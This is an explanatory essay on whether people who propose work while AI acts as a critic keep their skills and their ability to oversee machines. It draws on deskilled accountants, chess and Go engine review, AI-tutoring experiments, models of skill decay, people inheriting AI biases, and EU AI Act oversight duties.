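The program was a machine-first aid for most purposes. It produced a finished tax report, and the accountants, who were legally responsible for it, were supposed to check it. But they came to submit the reports without examining them, and they rarely opened the program's explanations of its calculations. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

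Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. Relying on the program saved time and caused no visible errors, so the accountants stopped following what it did. As their knowledge faded, they found the task harder to do alone and needed the program more. Managers had no reason to step in while the reports were correct. They had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but the training was voluntary for them, and one remembered tuning out. The appointed expert left soon after the firm dropped the program, taking most of the remaining knowledge with them.

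Sue had extensive experience before the program arrived, but two of her colleagues, Amy and Mary, joined at about the time it was introduced and never learned the difficult cases. Their lack of skill was mostly missed learning rather than deskilling. A firm that automates a task for seven years will usually end up with some employees who need to revive old knowledge and others who need to acquire it for the first time, and the two groups need different remedies.

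The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after those seven years, and people who are struggling with a new system may overestimate how much of their thinking the old one replaced. The missing entries are stronger evidence because they were actual errors with consequences, but they partly reflect the sudden loss of a tool that had done a step without notifying users.

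The accountants recovered their skills by working backwards from old reports to see how the program had reached its figures, studying tax law, writing their own manuals and attending newly compulsory courses. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. While they relearned, they did the work by hand and clients waited for correct accounts.

### What is missing for critics

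The software these practitioners used either marked findings during the search or did the task itself, leaving the person to watch or approve. None of it acted as a critic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence about clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. It was the Polish study, which also tested a concurrent aid.

The trial by Persell and colleagues, in which alerts questioned clinicians' orders for 18 months, comes closest to a long-term study of experienced practitioners using a machine critic. It measured whether clinicians followed three particular rules, but not how well they diagnosed or planned treatment without the alerts. It also had no group that received the machine's answer first. The case that critics preserve expertise better than aids that supply answers therefore rests on comparing different people doing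 different tasks.

Colonoscopy would be a good place to test the comparison directly, because the software already exists and the outcome is easy to count. One group of experienced endoscopists could see the marks live, as in Poland. Another could inspect each stretch of bowel first and then see marks only on what they had missed, while the camera was still close enough to go back. A third group would work without AI throughout, to allow for changes in the patients. The researchers would measure everyone's unaided detection before the trial, on AI-free days during it, and some months after removing the software. They would also have to record inspection time, because the delayed marks would make examinations longer and the researchers could mistake a more thorough search for better-preserved skill.

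## What chess and Go show about playing first and reviewing afterwards

Tournament chess players choose every move themselves, because the rules ban engines (programs that play and analyse chess) during the game. Afterwards, they can have an engine examine each move. Elite players have worked this way since about the late 1990s, when engines became strong enough to be useful to them, so chess offers the longest record of people making decisions and machines reviewing them. Each new tournament game also tests how well the players perform without an engine.

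### One review, step by step

*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) describes how players review their games on Lichess, a free chess website. The player replays a finished game move by move and sees how much advantage each move gained or lost, and what the best move would have been.

Take a trap that catches many beginners playing Black. White has aimed a bishop and a knight at the pawn on f7, next to Black's king, and has just captured a pawn in the centre. Black captures back with a knight. This looks natural, because it restores the balance of material. But an engine that considered the game level before this move might now put White 1.6 pawns ahead. (The exact figure varies with the engine.) Chess players measure such errors in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

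$$\text{error} = \text{value of best move} - \text{value of move played} = 0 - (-160) = 160$$

An error of 50 to 100 centipawns is commonly classed as an inaccuracy, one of 100 to 200 as a mistake, and anything larger as a blunder. Black has made a mistake. The engine would have moved the other knight to the edge of the board to attack White's bishop, even though this leaves Black a pawn down for now.

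In the terms of feedback research, the engine flags the error and gives the answer, but not the reason. The player still has to discover that White can sacrifice a knight on f7 to draw the black king into the middle of the board, where White's other pieces can attack it. A player who only memorises the engine's move will avoid this trap, but one who works out that the exposed king was the problem may avoid others as well.

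The player also has to judge how much the error matters. Losing 200 centipawns is serious in a level game but hardly matters in one that is already won. And the engine's top move may not suit the player, because it is chosen on the assumption that perfect play will follow. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a model on human games to find moves that people could follow up well. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, these moves improved the results of weaker and intermediate players, and for strong players they worked as well as a top engine's moves. The experiment measured only aided play, but the same problem arises when a player reviews a game, because the engine's best move may lead to a position the player would mishandle.

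### Elite chess players since 1985

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used a modern engine to score 11.6 million moves from elite tournament games between 1985 and 2021. About half the moves came from the 20 best players of each year, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65, and the rest came from their opponents. They looked for the effects of two waves of engine improvement. The first came in the late 1990s, when the internet spread and home computers became able to run strong engines. The second came in the late 2010s, when neural-network engines appeared.

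They found mostly gradual improvement. The table shows how closely each group's play followed the rating of the best engine available to players each year. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Measure of play | Top 20 | Top 20 juniors | Top 20 seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Share of moves matching the engine's choice | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.18 (not significant) |
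| Mistakes | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Blunders | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) | −0.45 |

These correlations, even the strong ones, are weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because engines and players both got better over 37 years, and any two things that rise over the same period will correlate. The improvement was also small. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of top players' moves that matched the engine's choice rose by about 2%. Strittmatter and colleagues had earlier found a rise of over 8%, but they studied only world champions and their opponents.

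The juniors are the exception. Their play improved abruptly around 1999, perhaps because they were still developing their understanding of the game when strong engines reached their homes. But large databases of games became widely available online at about the same time, and studying other people's games may have helped them as much as engine review did.

The neural-network engines had no clear effect on the best players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a smaller analysis of 2.8 million decisions, had reported substantial gains at both waves, so the finding may depend on the sample or the method. Bilalić and colleagues point out that older engines were already far stronger than any human, and the new ones added fewer than 30 rating points to a lead of several hundred. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player of the period, said in June 2019 that the neural-network program AlphaZero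 had changed his style. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, but his moves in 2018 and 2019 were no more accurate than in the early 2010s.

The record is more useful as evidence against deskilling. Elite players have had excellent engines for over two decades, and their unaided play has not declined, apart from a dip in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster games and playing from home during the pandemic may explain the dip. Chess players still have to play without engines at every tournament, unlike the accountants who forgot how to manage fixed assets after they stopped doing the work themselves.

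### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Go allows a clearer comparison because strong programs arrived suddenly. AlphaGo, made by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The public could study some of its games but could not use it to analyze other positions. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero became available, which let players analyze any position.

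Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated how much worse it was than the engine's choice:

$$\Delta = V(\text{engine's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

Here $V$ is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the engine's move would leave a 52% chance and the player's move leaves 48.5%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, about the average in the study.

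The gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could only study a superior player's moves, but fell markedly once they had Leela Zero and similar programs. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned from seeing the machine's reasoning as well as its moves, though this "reasoning" consisted of win probabilities and lines of likely play. A simpler explanation is that players could now analyse the positions that puzzled them, including those from their own games.

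Players doing military service at the time could not study with the programs, and they did not improve. This suggests that access to the programs mattered, although soldiers presumably also had less time for ordinary practice.

The players with access improved their play in the first 50 moves of a game, but showed no visible gain between moves 51 and 140. Games averaged 216 moves, so the gain covered roughly the first quarter.

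That raises the question of whether players had merely memorised better openings. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this on the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, 5.8 million moves in all. Play had improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and then improved sharply. Three results count against memorisation as the whole explanation:

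- About 60% of the players' moves differed from the engine's first choice, and these moves also improved.
- By move 21, the sequence of moves was new in 99% of games, yet play improved up to about move 50.
- Players responded better even when the opponent had just departed from the engine's recommended line.

The researchers also looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves gave players a chance of winning about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Players also made their first novel move earlier in the game. They seem to have become better at finding good new moves, which copying alone would not explain.

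The tests do not fully rule out memorization. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, and these can recur in otherwise new games. A player who departs from the engine's first choice may also be playing its second choice from memory.

Younger players seem to have gained most. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Choi and colleagues in which Go decisions improved by about two percentage points within two years of a free engine's release, and considerably more among younger players than older ones. In chess, the best juniors also showed the clearest jump. Younger players may learn more easily, or they may spend more time with new software.

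Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn than chess players. In the ratings they cite, the best Go program before AlphaGo was rated about 2,000 and the best human almost 4,000, while AlphaZero later exceeded 5,000. Go professionals went from having no useful program to learn from to having a superhuman one, whereas chess masters had already had superhuman engines for about a decade when neural networks arrived.

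### Other explanations for the gains

Players use engines to prepare openings before games as well as to review them afterwards, and in preparation the moves often come from the engine. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine. Bilalić and colleagues excluded only the first ten moves of each game, so their figures may still include much memorised play.

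Preparing before games explains the Go results at least as well as reviewing them afterwards does. Professionals made their largest errors in the middle game, so an engine reviewing their play would have had the most to correct there, but their middle-game play did not improve. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that the middle game may be too complex, and vary too much from one game to the next, for players to draw general lessons from it.

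People also use engines as opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) found that early chess computers improved people's play by replacing scarce human training partners. The extra practice could have helped these players without any review. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, and the players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes.

Selection could explain part of the chess record, because each year's top 20 may include different people. As more people get access to good training, the best 20 will tend to be stronger even if nobody learns anything from engine review. The Go studies largely avoid this problem by comparing players with themselves over time. However, they cannot rule out that players practised harder after AlphaGo. Lee Sedol said the match made him realise he must study Go more.

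All these studies use an engine to judge the quality of play. That is reasonable when the engine is far stronger than the players, but someone who learns an engine's preferences can get higher ratings from it without winning more games against people.

### What ordinary players gain from reviewing

Riedl and Bogert come closest to testing post-game review itself. They collected 403,010 games that about 52,000 people played against bots on Lichess, up to each person's fiftieth game. Lichess records whether someone has requested an engine analysis of a game. The human player almost certainly made the request, since a bot has no use for the analysis.

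Players reviewed about 21% of their wins but 11% of their losses. The total number of games they had reviewed did not predict how accurately they played next, but reviewed wins and losses showed opposite patterns. Each reviewed loss was associated with accuracy about 0.05 points higher on a 100-point scale, and each reviewed win with accuracy about 0.05 points lower. At that rate, a player would need to review 20 losses to gain one point.

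Even this small benefit may arise because players who review their losses are more motivated. Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of reviewing from that of motivation, using whether a player had ever used the analysis feature and how many games other people analysed that day. After this correction, reviewing had no detectable effect on average, for either wins or losses. The correction is not entirely convincing, because more motivated players probably discover the feature sooner.

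The study also recorded only whether players clicked to review a game, so a player who glanced at the accuracy score counted the same as one who spent an hour finding out why a move failed. Players took an average of 53 days to play 50 games, which is very short compared with a professional's career. The result is therefore better evidence about offering people a review than about what a careful review can teach.

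Stronger players were more willing to review their losses and improved more from each review, by 0.037 points compared with 0.021 for weaker players. These figures don't correct for motivation, but they suggest that an optional critic may widen gaps in skill.

Riedl and Bogert also found that players' openings became less varied after Lichess updated its analysis feature. This is compatible with the rise in novelty among Go professionals, because if everyone adopts the same new move, play becomes more novel compared with the past and less varied across players. This convergence is the pull towards the machine's solution that Irandoust feared from differential critics.

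### Adding a button that reveals the move

Tournament rules stop players from asking for a move when they get stuck. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess club members that tested what happens when learners can ask for one.

The researchers' own page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, explains that both groups played against an engine matched to their level and got an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. The alert did not reveal the move. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it and explained why it mattered. The only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played. Some accounts say that the group without the button received only "automatic tips",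 which could wrongly suggest that the program told those players what to play.

| | Alerts and feedback only | Alerts, feedback and button |
|---|---|---|
| Help before the move | Alert that a strong move exists | The same alert, plus the move itself on request |
| Help after the move | Confirmation or correction, with a reason | The same |
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |

Both groups therefore had a critic, and adding the option of machine-first help more than halved the improvement. However, the critic did more than critique, because its alert also told players when to think hard. Tournament players have to recognise critical moments themselves, which is part of the skill.

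*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Poulidis, reports that players with a button for requesting AI help did significantly better in training games at first. But their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, and by then the players without the button had caught up. The harm to learning came from requests on problems that were difficult but within the player's ability. Requests on very easy or very hard problems made little difference.

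Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, which may partly explain why they learned less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. That would explain less than half of the difference between the groups. The rest presumably comes from what players did during the games.

Players relied on the button too much even when they knew the risk. One told the researchers that "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", according to Knowledge at Wharton. Stronger players overused it too. The button reduced learning less for those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than comparable players without it. When the researchers asked the button group what help they would want in future training, the most popular answer, at 40%, was no tips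 at all.

The experiment had no randomised group without AI, so it cannot show that alerts and feedback beat ordinary practice. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that both groups improved more than club players who did not take part and had no access to the platform. But participants had volunteered and could earn bonuses of up to $150, so they may have been keener or practised more. The comparison between the two groups is firm, and it suggests that tournament players may benefit as much from the ban on engines during play as from the reviews afterwards.

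### Thinking aloud and asking for the move

With a chat assistant, users can choose to ask for a move or to propose one and ask for comments. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* examines which habits are associated with better play later, in two simpler board games. The researchers recruited people who did not consider themselves skilled at the game. Participants made their first move alone, then continued with an assistant based on GPT-5.5 that had access to the best move and would reveal it on request. Afterwards they played similar positions without help.

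Among 139 people who played Connect Four, those who did well alone had more often told the assistant what they were thinking, while those who did badly had more often just asked what to do. One of those who did well wrote, "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities".

The same pattern appeared among 111 people who played the board game Othello. Those who asked the assistant for solutions in a larger share of their messages tended to do better while it was available (a correlation of 0.38) but worse when they later played alone (−0.22). Those who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages tended to play better alone (0.36).

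Unlike the chess-club experiment, the Othello study had a comparison group of 100 people without AI. Assistant users as a whole had no reliable lead over this group afterwards, but those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages had a modest lead of 1.78 discs per game.

People who think aloud may simply be more thoughtful players. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the first move, the player's confidence in it and the player's self-rated skill. But one move is a crude measure of ability, and the researchers did not assign anyone to think aloud. The habit may therefore be a sign of learning rather than its cause. The same uncertainty applies to Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where people who asked for more help tended to do worse afterwards.

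How people phrased their messages affected the assistant's replies. The researchers rewrote real messages and sent them to four different models, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. The models gave the answer more often when a message was rewritten as a direct request for the next move. They described the board more often when it was rewritten as a question about the previous move, such as whether it had been a mistake. Players who received more descriptions of the board did somewhat better when they later played alone, and those who received more answers did somewhat worse. The researchers did not test whether teaching people to ask about the move they have just made would improve their later play.

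## Whether people who propose stay competent to oversee machines

Chess players want to stay good at chess whatever machines can do. Hospitals, airlines and accounting firms have a different reason to preserve their employees' skill, because they rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. If people who propose while a machine reviews stay skilled enough to do this, critics would be a safer way to use AI than software that supplies answers. The argument has four premises:

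1. Proposing keeps people practising.
2. Practice with critiques maintains skill at proposing.
3. Skill at proposing carries over to judging a machine's output.
4. Overseeing a machine requires that judgement.

When a machine critiques people's work, they practise proposing, but overseeing a machine requires them to judge what it proposes. The argument therefore depends on practice at proposing also preparing people to judge. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people who keep proposing stay good at proposing.

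### How practice and forgetting balance

The claim that proposing keeps people practising sounds almost true by definition. But a doctor who expects comments can enter a careful plan or a rough one, and the rough one involves much less practice. A simple model makes the difference clearer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

$$s_{\text{next}} = s + a\,e\,(1-s) - d\,s$$

Here $s$ is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and $e$ is the share of the reasoning they do themselves. The learning rate $a$ sets how much they gain from each case, and $d$ sets how much they forget between cases. Suppose $a$ is 0.05 and $d$ is 0.01. Someone with a skill of 0.6 who does all the reasoning gains 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 on the next case and loses 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so their skill rises to 0.614. Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

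$$s^* = \frac{ae}{ae+d}$$

| Way of working (all figures invented) | Learning rate $a$ | Share of reasoning $e$ | Skill settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.05 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Machine does most of the reasoning | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Critic that teaches, full effort | 0.10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Critic that teaches, half the effort | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Critic that teaches, little effort | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
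| Critic that teaches nothing, full effort | 0.05 | 1 | 0.83 |

A critic can raise the learning rate $a$ by explaining mistakes, but it can also lower $e$, the amount of reasoning people do, by making careful work seem less necessary. Only the product $ae$ matters, so if critiques double the learning rate, people can do half the reasoning and end up no worse than if they worked alone.

The last row matters for the premise about maintaining skill because it suggests that people who keep doing the reasoning can stay as good as they would be alone, even if critiques teach them nothing. This may be why elite chess players have kept their skill through two decades of engine review, even though Riedl and Bogert could not detect a benefit from reviewing games once they corrected for motivation.

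The model predicts that people regain skill faster than they lose it. When someone goes from doing all the reasoning to doing a fifth of it, half of the eventual drop in skill occurs within about 34 cases. If they go back to doing all of it, they close half the remaining gap in about 11 cases. The faster recovery follows from an assumption that people learn fastest when they know least, which may be wrong for skills that build on earlier ones.

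Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, make the opposite assumption, that people with almost no skill learn very slowly. In their model, a person hands a share $p$ of tasks to an AI, practises on the rest, and loses skill only through the tasks they hand over. If $p$ is fixed, skill settles at:

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

$\Delta$ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If it is 2, someone who delegates 20% of tasks settles at 0.67, and someone who delegates 80% settles at 0.11.

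But people do not usually keep $p$ fixed. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people delegate more when the AI's results are better than their own and less when they are worse. A person then has two stable outcomes. They either become fully skilled and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and fall to the skill level they would have without any practice. When $\Delta$ is 2 and the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, a person who delegates a third of their tasks is balanced between the two outcomes, and delegating slightly more leads to the low-skill one. A better AI makes that outcome more likely, and results can look better than without AI for some time before they get worse.

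In these terms, the best argument for a critic is that it takes away the choice to delegate. Requiring people to propose first is like fixing $p$, so reliance cannot gradually increase as it did in the chess-club experiment. But the rule cannot control how much thought people put into the first version.

Huang and Vishnoi offer their model as a description of possible patterns, not as a forecast. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a similar model to predict that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve 92% more capability than in their baseline simulation. This figure deserves little confidence. They estimated how fast people forget from a single result in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. Because the model has one adjustable number for each result, it was almost certain to fit. They also treat the failure of 38% of pilots on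 a test as a 38% loss of skill, although a pass rate does not measure each pilot's skill.

### Less effort because a check follows

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) gives a reason to expect people to try less when they have help. In simplified notation, a person chooses the effort $x$ that maximises:

$$p(x+h) - \gamma x$$

Here $h$ is the machine's help, $p$ is now the performance that effort and help produce together, and $\gamma$ is the burden of each unit of effort. Suppose that each extra unit improves performance by less than the one before. The person then stops when another unit would improve performance by less than $\gamma$, and that point depends only on the total, $x+h$. Someone who would put in 10 units alone puts in 6 when given help worth 4. The work is just as good, but the person has practised less. Since skill in this model grows with effort, more assistance can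 eventually reduce productivity.

A critic counts as this kind of help if people expect it to catch their mistakes. That expectation may be why Yan's students who worked alone with ChatGPT never improved their first drafts. But saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, because they did no better on the final essay, which they wrote without ChatGPT.

The theory also leaves out reasons people might try harder. Buçinca's participants disliked being critiqued, and people may take more care over a proposal to avoid criticism. They have another reason if their employer can see how often the critic objects. It is therefore unclear whether a critic lowers effort overall, and the effect probably varies between workplaces.

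An employer could test whether expecting a review from the critic reduces people's effort by choosing some low-risk cases at random and telling staff in advance that the critic will not review them. If people's first proposals were better on those cases than on the rest, expecting a review would be reducing their effort. The comparison has to use first proposals because revisions include the critic's help.

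### Learning the machine's errors

Practice with a critic can also teach people the wrong thing. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. Some of them saw an AI's diagnosis above each picture. The AI was always wrong on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on all the others.

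The table shows the share of these samples that participants misclassified. In the second experiment, one group had the AI at first and the other never had it. In the third, both groups worked with and without it, in opposite orders.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
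| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it. They also tended to extend the mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which there was no right answer. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that some participants may only have been slow to start looking carefully again, because the unaided phase came straight after the aided one. The experiments do not show how long the errors would have lasted.

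*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that giving an answer before seeing the AI's did not protect people from the AI's bias. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The correct answer was "more sad" for half the sets of faces, but the AI chose it for about 65%.

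The researchers focused mainly on the first answers, which participants gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the AI, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. By then they had absorbed most of its bias, even though they had committed to their own judgement first every time.

This is a serious problem for oversight, because an overseer who shares a machine's error won't notice it in the machine's answer. It is also hard to avoid, since people pick up a critic's errors the same way they pick up its good advice. Glickman and Sharot report that an accurate AI improved people's judgement. Their AI gave no reasons, though, and an expert might reject a bad critique after reading a bad reason for it. But a bad critique can also come with true facts, and people in Buçinca's experiment often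 followed such critiques.

Warnings about AI error help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that people who were told the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to adopt its mistakes than people who were told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

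### Too little practice where the machine fails

A good critic is rarely wrong, so people who work with one get little practice at catching its mistakes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) puts this into a formula. If an AI works properly with probability $\pi$, a fully engaged worker closes this fraction of the remaining gap in their skill in each period:

$$\varphi\,\pi\,(1-\pi)$$

The number $\varphi$ sets the overall speed of learning. The formula is based on the assumption that the worker needs both to learn from good output when the AI works and to practise taking over when it fails. Learning is fastest when the AI works half the time, at 0.25$\varphi$. It falls to 0.09$\varphi$ at 90% reliability and to about 0.01$\varphi$ at 99%, by which point failures are rare enough for people to stop expecting them.

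The formula probably exaggerates the problem when machines act as critics, because someone who proposes a solution to every case practises whether or not the machine fails. The paper also considers versions in which people learn without failures. The formula applies better to the narrower skill of telling a good critique from a bad one.

Most people practice that skill only when a critic raises a false objection, which at least prompts them to defend their decision. They get no such prompt when a critic wrongly stays silent. Even a false objection teaches them little if they never find out that it was false.

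*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which people had almost no chance to practise disagreeing with the machine. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they first judged four items alone. They then discussed each item with an AI based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them if they were wrong and agreed with them if they were right. After giving their final answers, they judged new items alone. This is close to working with a critic, because the person always answered before the discussion.

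The AI helped a great deal while it was there. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. But the 67 people who completed the study did not get better at judging news alone:

| Accuracy alone | Change from first session to last |
|---|---|
| New items just after talking to the AI | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, before talking to the AI | −6.8 points (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

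The larger fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it came almost entirely from fake items. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. The study cannot establish this because no group did the same task for four weeks without AI. People may have been bored or tired by the last session. The researchers also spread 49 items over the three sessions, so the later ones may have been harder. Trattner likewise argues that the lack of a comparison group limits conclusions about the cause of the decline.

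The smaller fall is the better measure of lasting skill because it was recorded two weeks after the last conversation. That fall could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two falls suggests that much of the larger one was temporary. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that three sessions of being corrected taught people little, but weak evidence that the sessions made them worse.

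Before the study, the researchers removed six items that the AI had misclassified. This made the AI more helpful, but it meant that participants who disagreed with its verdict were almost always wrong. Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99% of those they started with a right one. Over the four weeks, they also expressed agreement with the AI increasingly often. This was sensible because the AI was nearly always right, but it prepared them poorly to oversee an AI that is sometimes wrong.

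Employers could deal with this by mixing known false critiques into training cases and telling people afterwards which ones were false. Park and colleagues' simulations also predict that periodic AI failures preserve skill, although the weaknesses of their model apply here too. Planting errors in the care of real patients would be too dangerous.

### Whether proposing and judging are the same skill

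Someone who keeps all their skill at proposing may still be poor at judging a machine. The clearest example is Vicente and Matute's third experiment. Participants who began without the AI made errors on only 7% of the critical samples, so they knew how to do the task. When they then worked with an AI that gave wrong answers on the same kind of sample, their error rate rose to 37%. Working alone first did not protect them, although the researchers had expected it to.

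These participants had the skill but did not use it. Results varied widely, which suggests that some people followed nearly all of the wrong advice and others almost none. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so many probably knew it was fallible and followed it anyway. Counting coloured cells for a few minutes is very different from practising medicine for years, and experts may be more willing to trust their own judgement. But the experiment does show that people who can produce the right answer can still fail to notice a wrong one.

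Proofreading gives another reason to treat the two skills separately. In Lin's experiment, students who saw only underlining learned to detect misspelled words but not to correct them, so people may also be able to learn to correct errors without learning to detect them.

Machines also make different mistakes from people. A doctor who has received critiques for years learns where their own reasoning tends to go wrong, but a language model might invent a test result, which few doctors would do or think to check for.

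Some evidence supports the other side. Technologists tended to do better with the blood-bank critic than without it, even on a case that its knowledge did not fully cover. But this may be because they had just worked through the case and could compare their own answer with the machine's, not because of skill built up over years. If so, even a skilled overseer who sees only the machine's answer would lack that benefit, and overseers should solve at least some cases themselves before looking at it. This would take up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases or for the riskiest ones.

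The model of practice and forgetting can treat proposing and checking as two skills. Suppose a critic raises the learning rate for proposing to 0.08, and the person still does all the proposing. Skill at proposing settles at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for someone working alone. If the person leaves 80% of the checking to the critic and learns no faster from the checking they still do, skill at checking settles at 0.50. A test of proposing alone would miss this lower skill at checking and suggest that the person was becoming a better overseer.

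The blood-bank, essay and chess studies tested people on producing new work, so they don't show whether practice at proposing solutions carries over to reviewing a machine's. A direct test would train one group to propose solutions with a critic and another to review a machine's solutions with feedback on what they missed. Both groups would then look for planted errors in new machine-written solutions. If the first group found about as many errors as the second, the case for carryover would be much stronger. If it found far fewer, people who work with critics would need separate practice at reviewing machines' work.

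### When oversight needs the overseer's own skill

Some oversight requires little skill at the task. The accounting firm's clients did not need to know how to calculate the missing entries to see that its balance sheets did not add up, but the firm needed consultants to find the errors. Simple checks can therefore detect some failures, but an organisation still needs experts who can work out what happened and take over.

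Keeping their skill may also not be enough for overseers, because they need to be good relative to the machine. Elite chess players have kept their skill, but a grandmaster who overruled a modern engine would nearly always choose a worse move. Riva and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI.

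Oversight does not always require judging the machine's output. In tasks where the machine is usually better, an overseer who reconsiders every answer may do more harm than good. Overseers' expertise is most useful when they know something the machine does not, such as what a patient has just told them, or when they can recognise that a case is unlike those the machine handles well. However, a reliable machine gives them little reason to practise handling such cases.

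Where human expertise matters, employers also have to think about the next generation of overseers. Riva and colleagues report a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved drafting, most of all among juniors. On a later task without AI, the benefit appeared mainly among senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain. This fits Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which even modest delegation can keep people who start with little skill from developing it. Requiring juniors to propose first might help them, but the experiment, as Riva and colleagues describe it, did not compare drafting help with critiques.

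### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers certain listed uses and certain products subject to EU safety law. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, says organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support.

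The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what a high-risk AI system must enable its human overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. That last concern would apply to a high-risk critic, since it advises on such decisions.

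These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| High-risk AI system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in the Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
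| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A weaker duty already applies to AI systems in general. Providers and organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment adds that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy, but it keeps the competence requirement for overseers of high-risk systems.

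The law does not specify how much competence is necessary or how an employer should measure it, a criticism Vicente and Matute make in their 2026 paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of setting clear standards for effective oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but even less specific requirements for human involvement.

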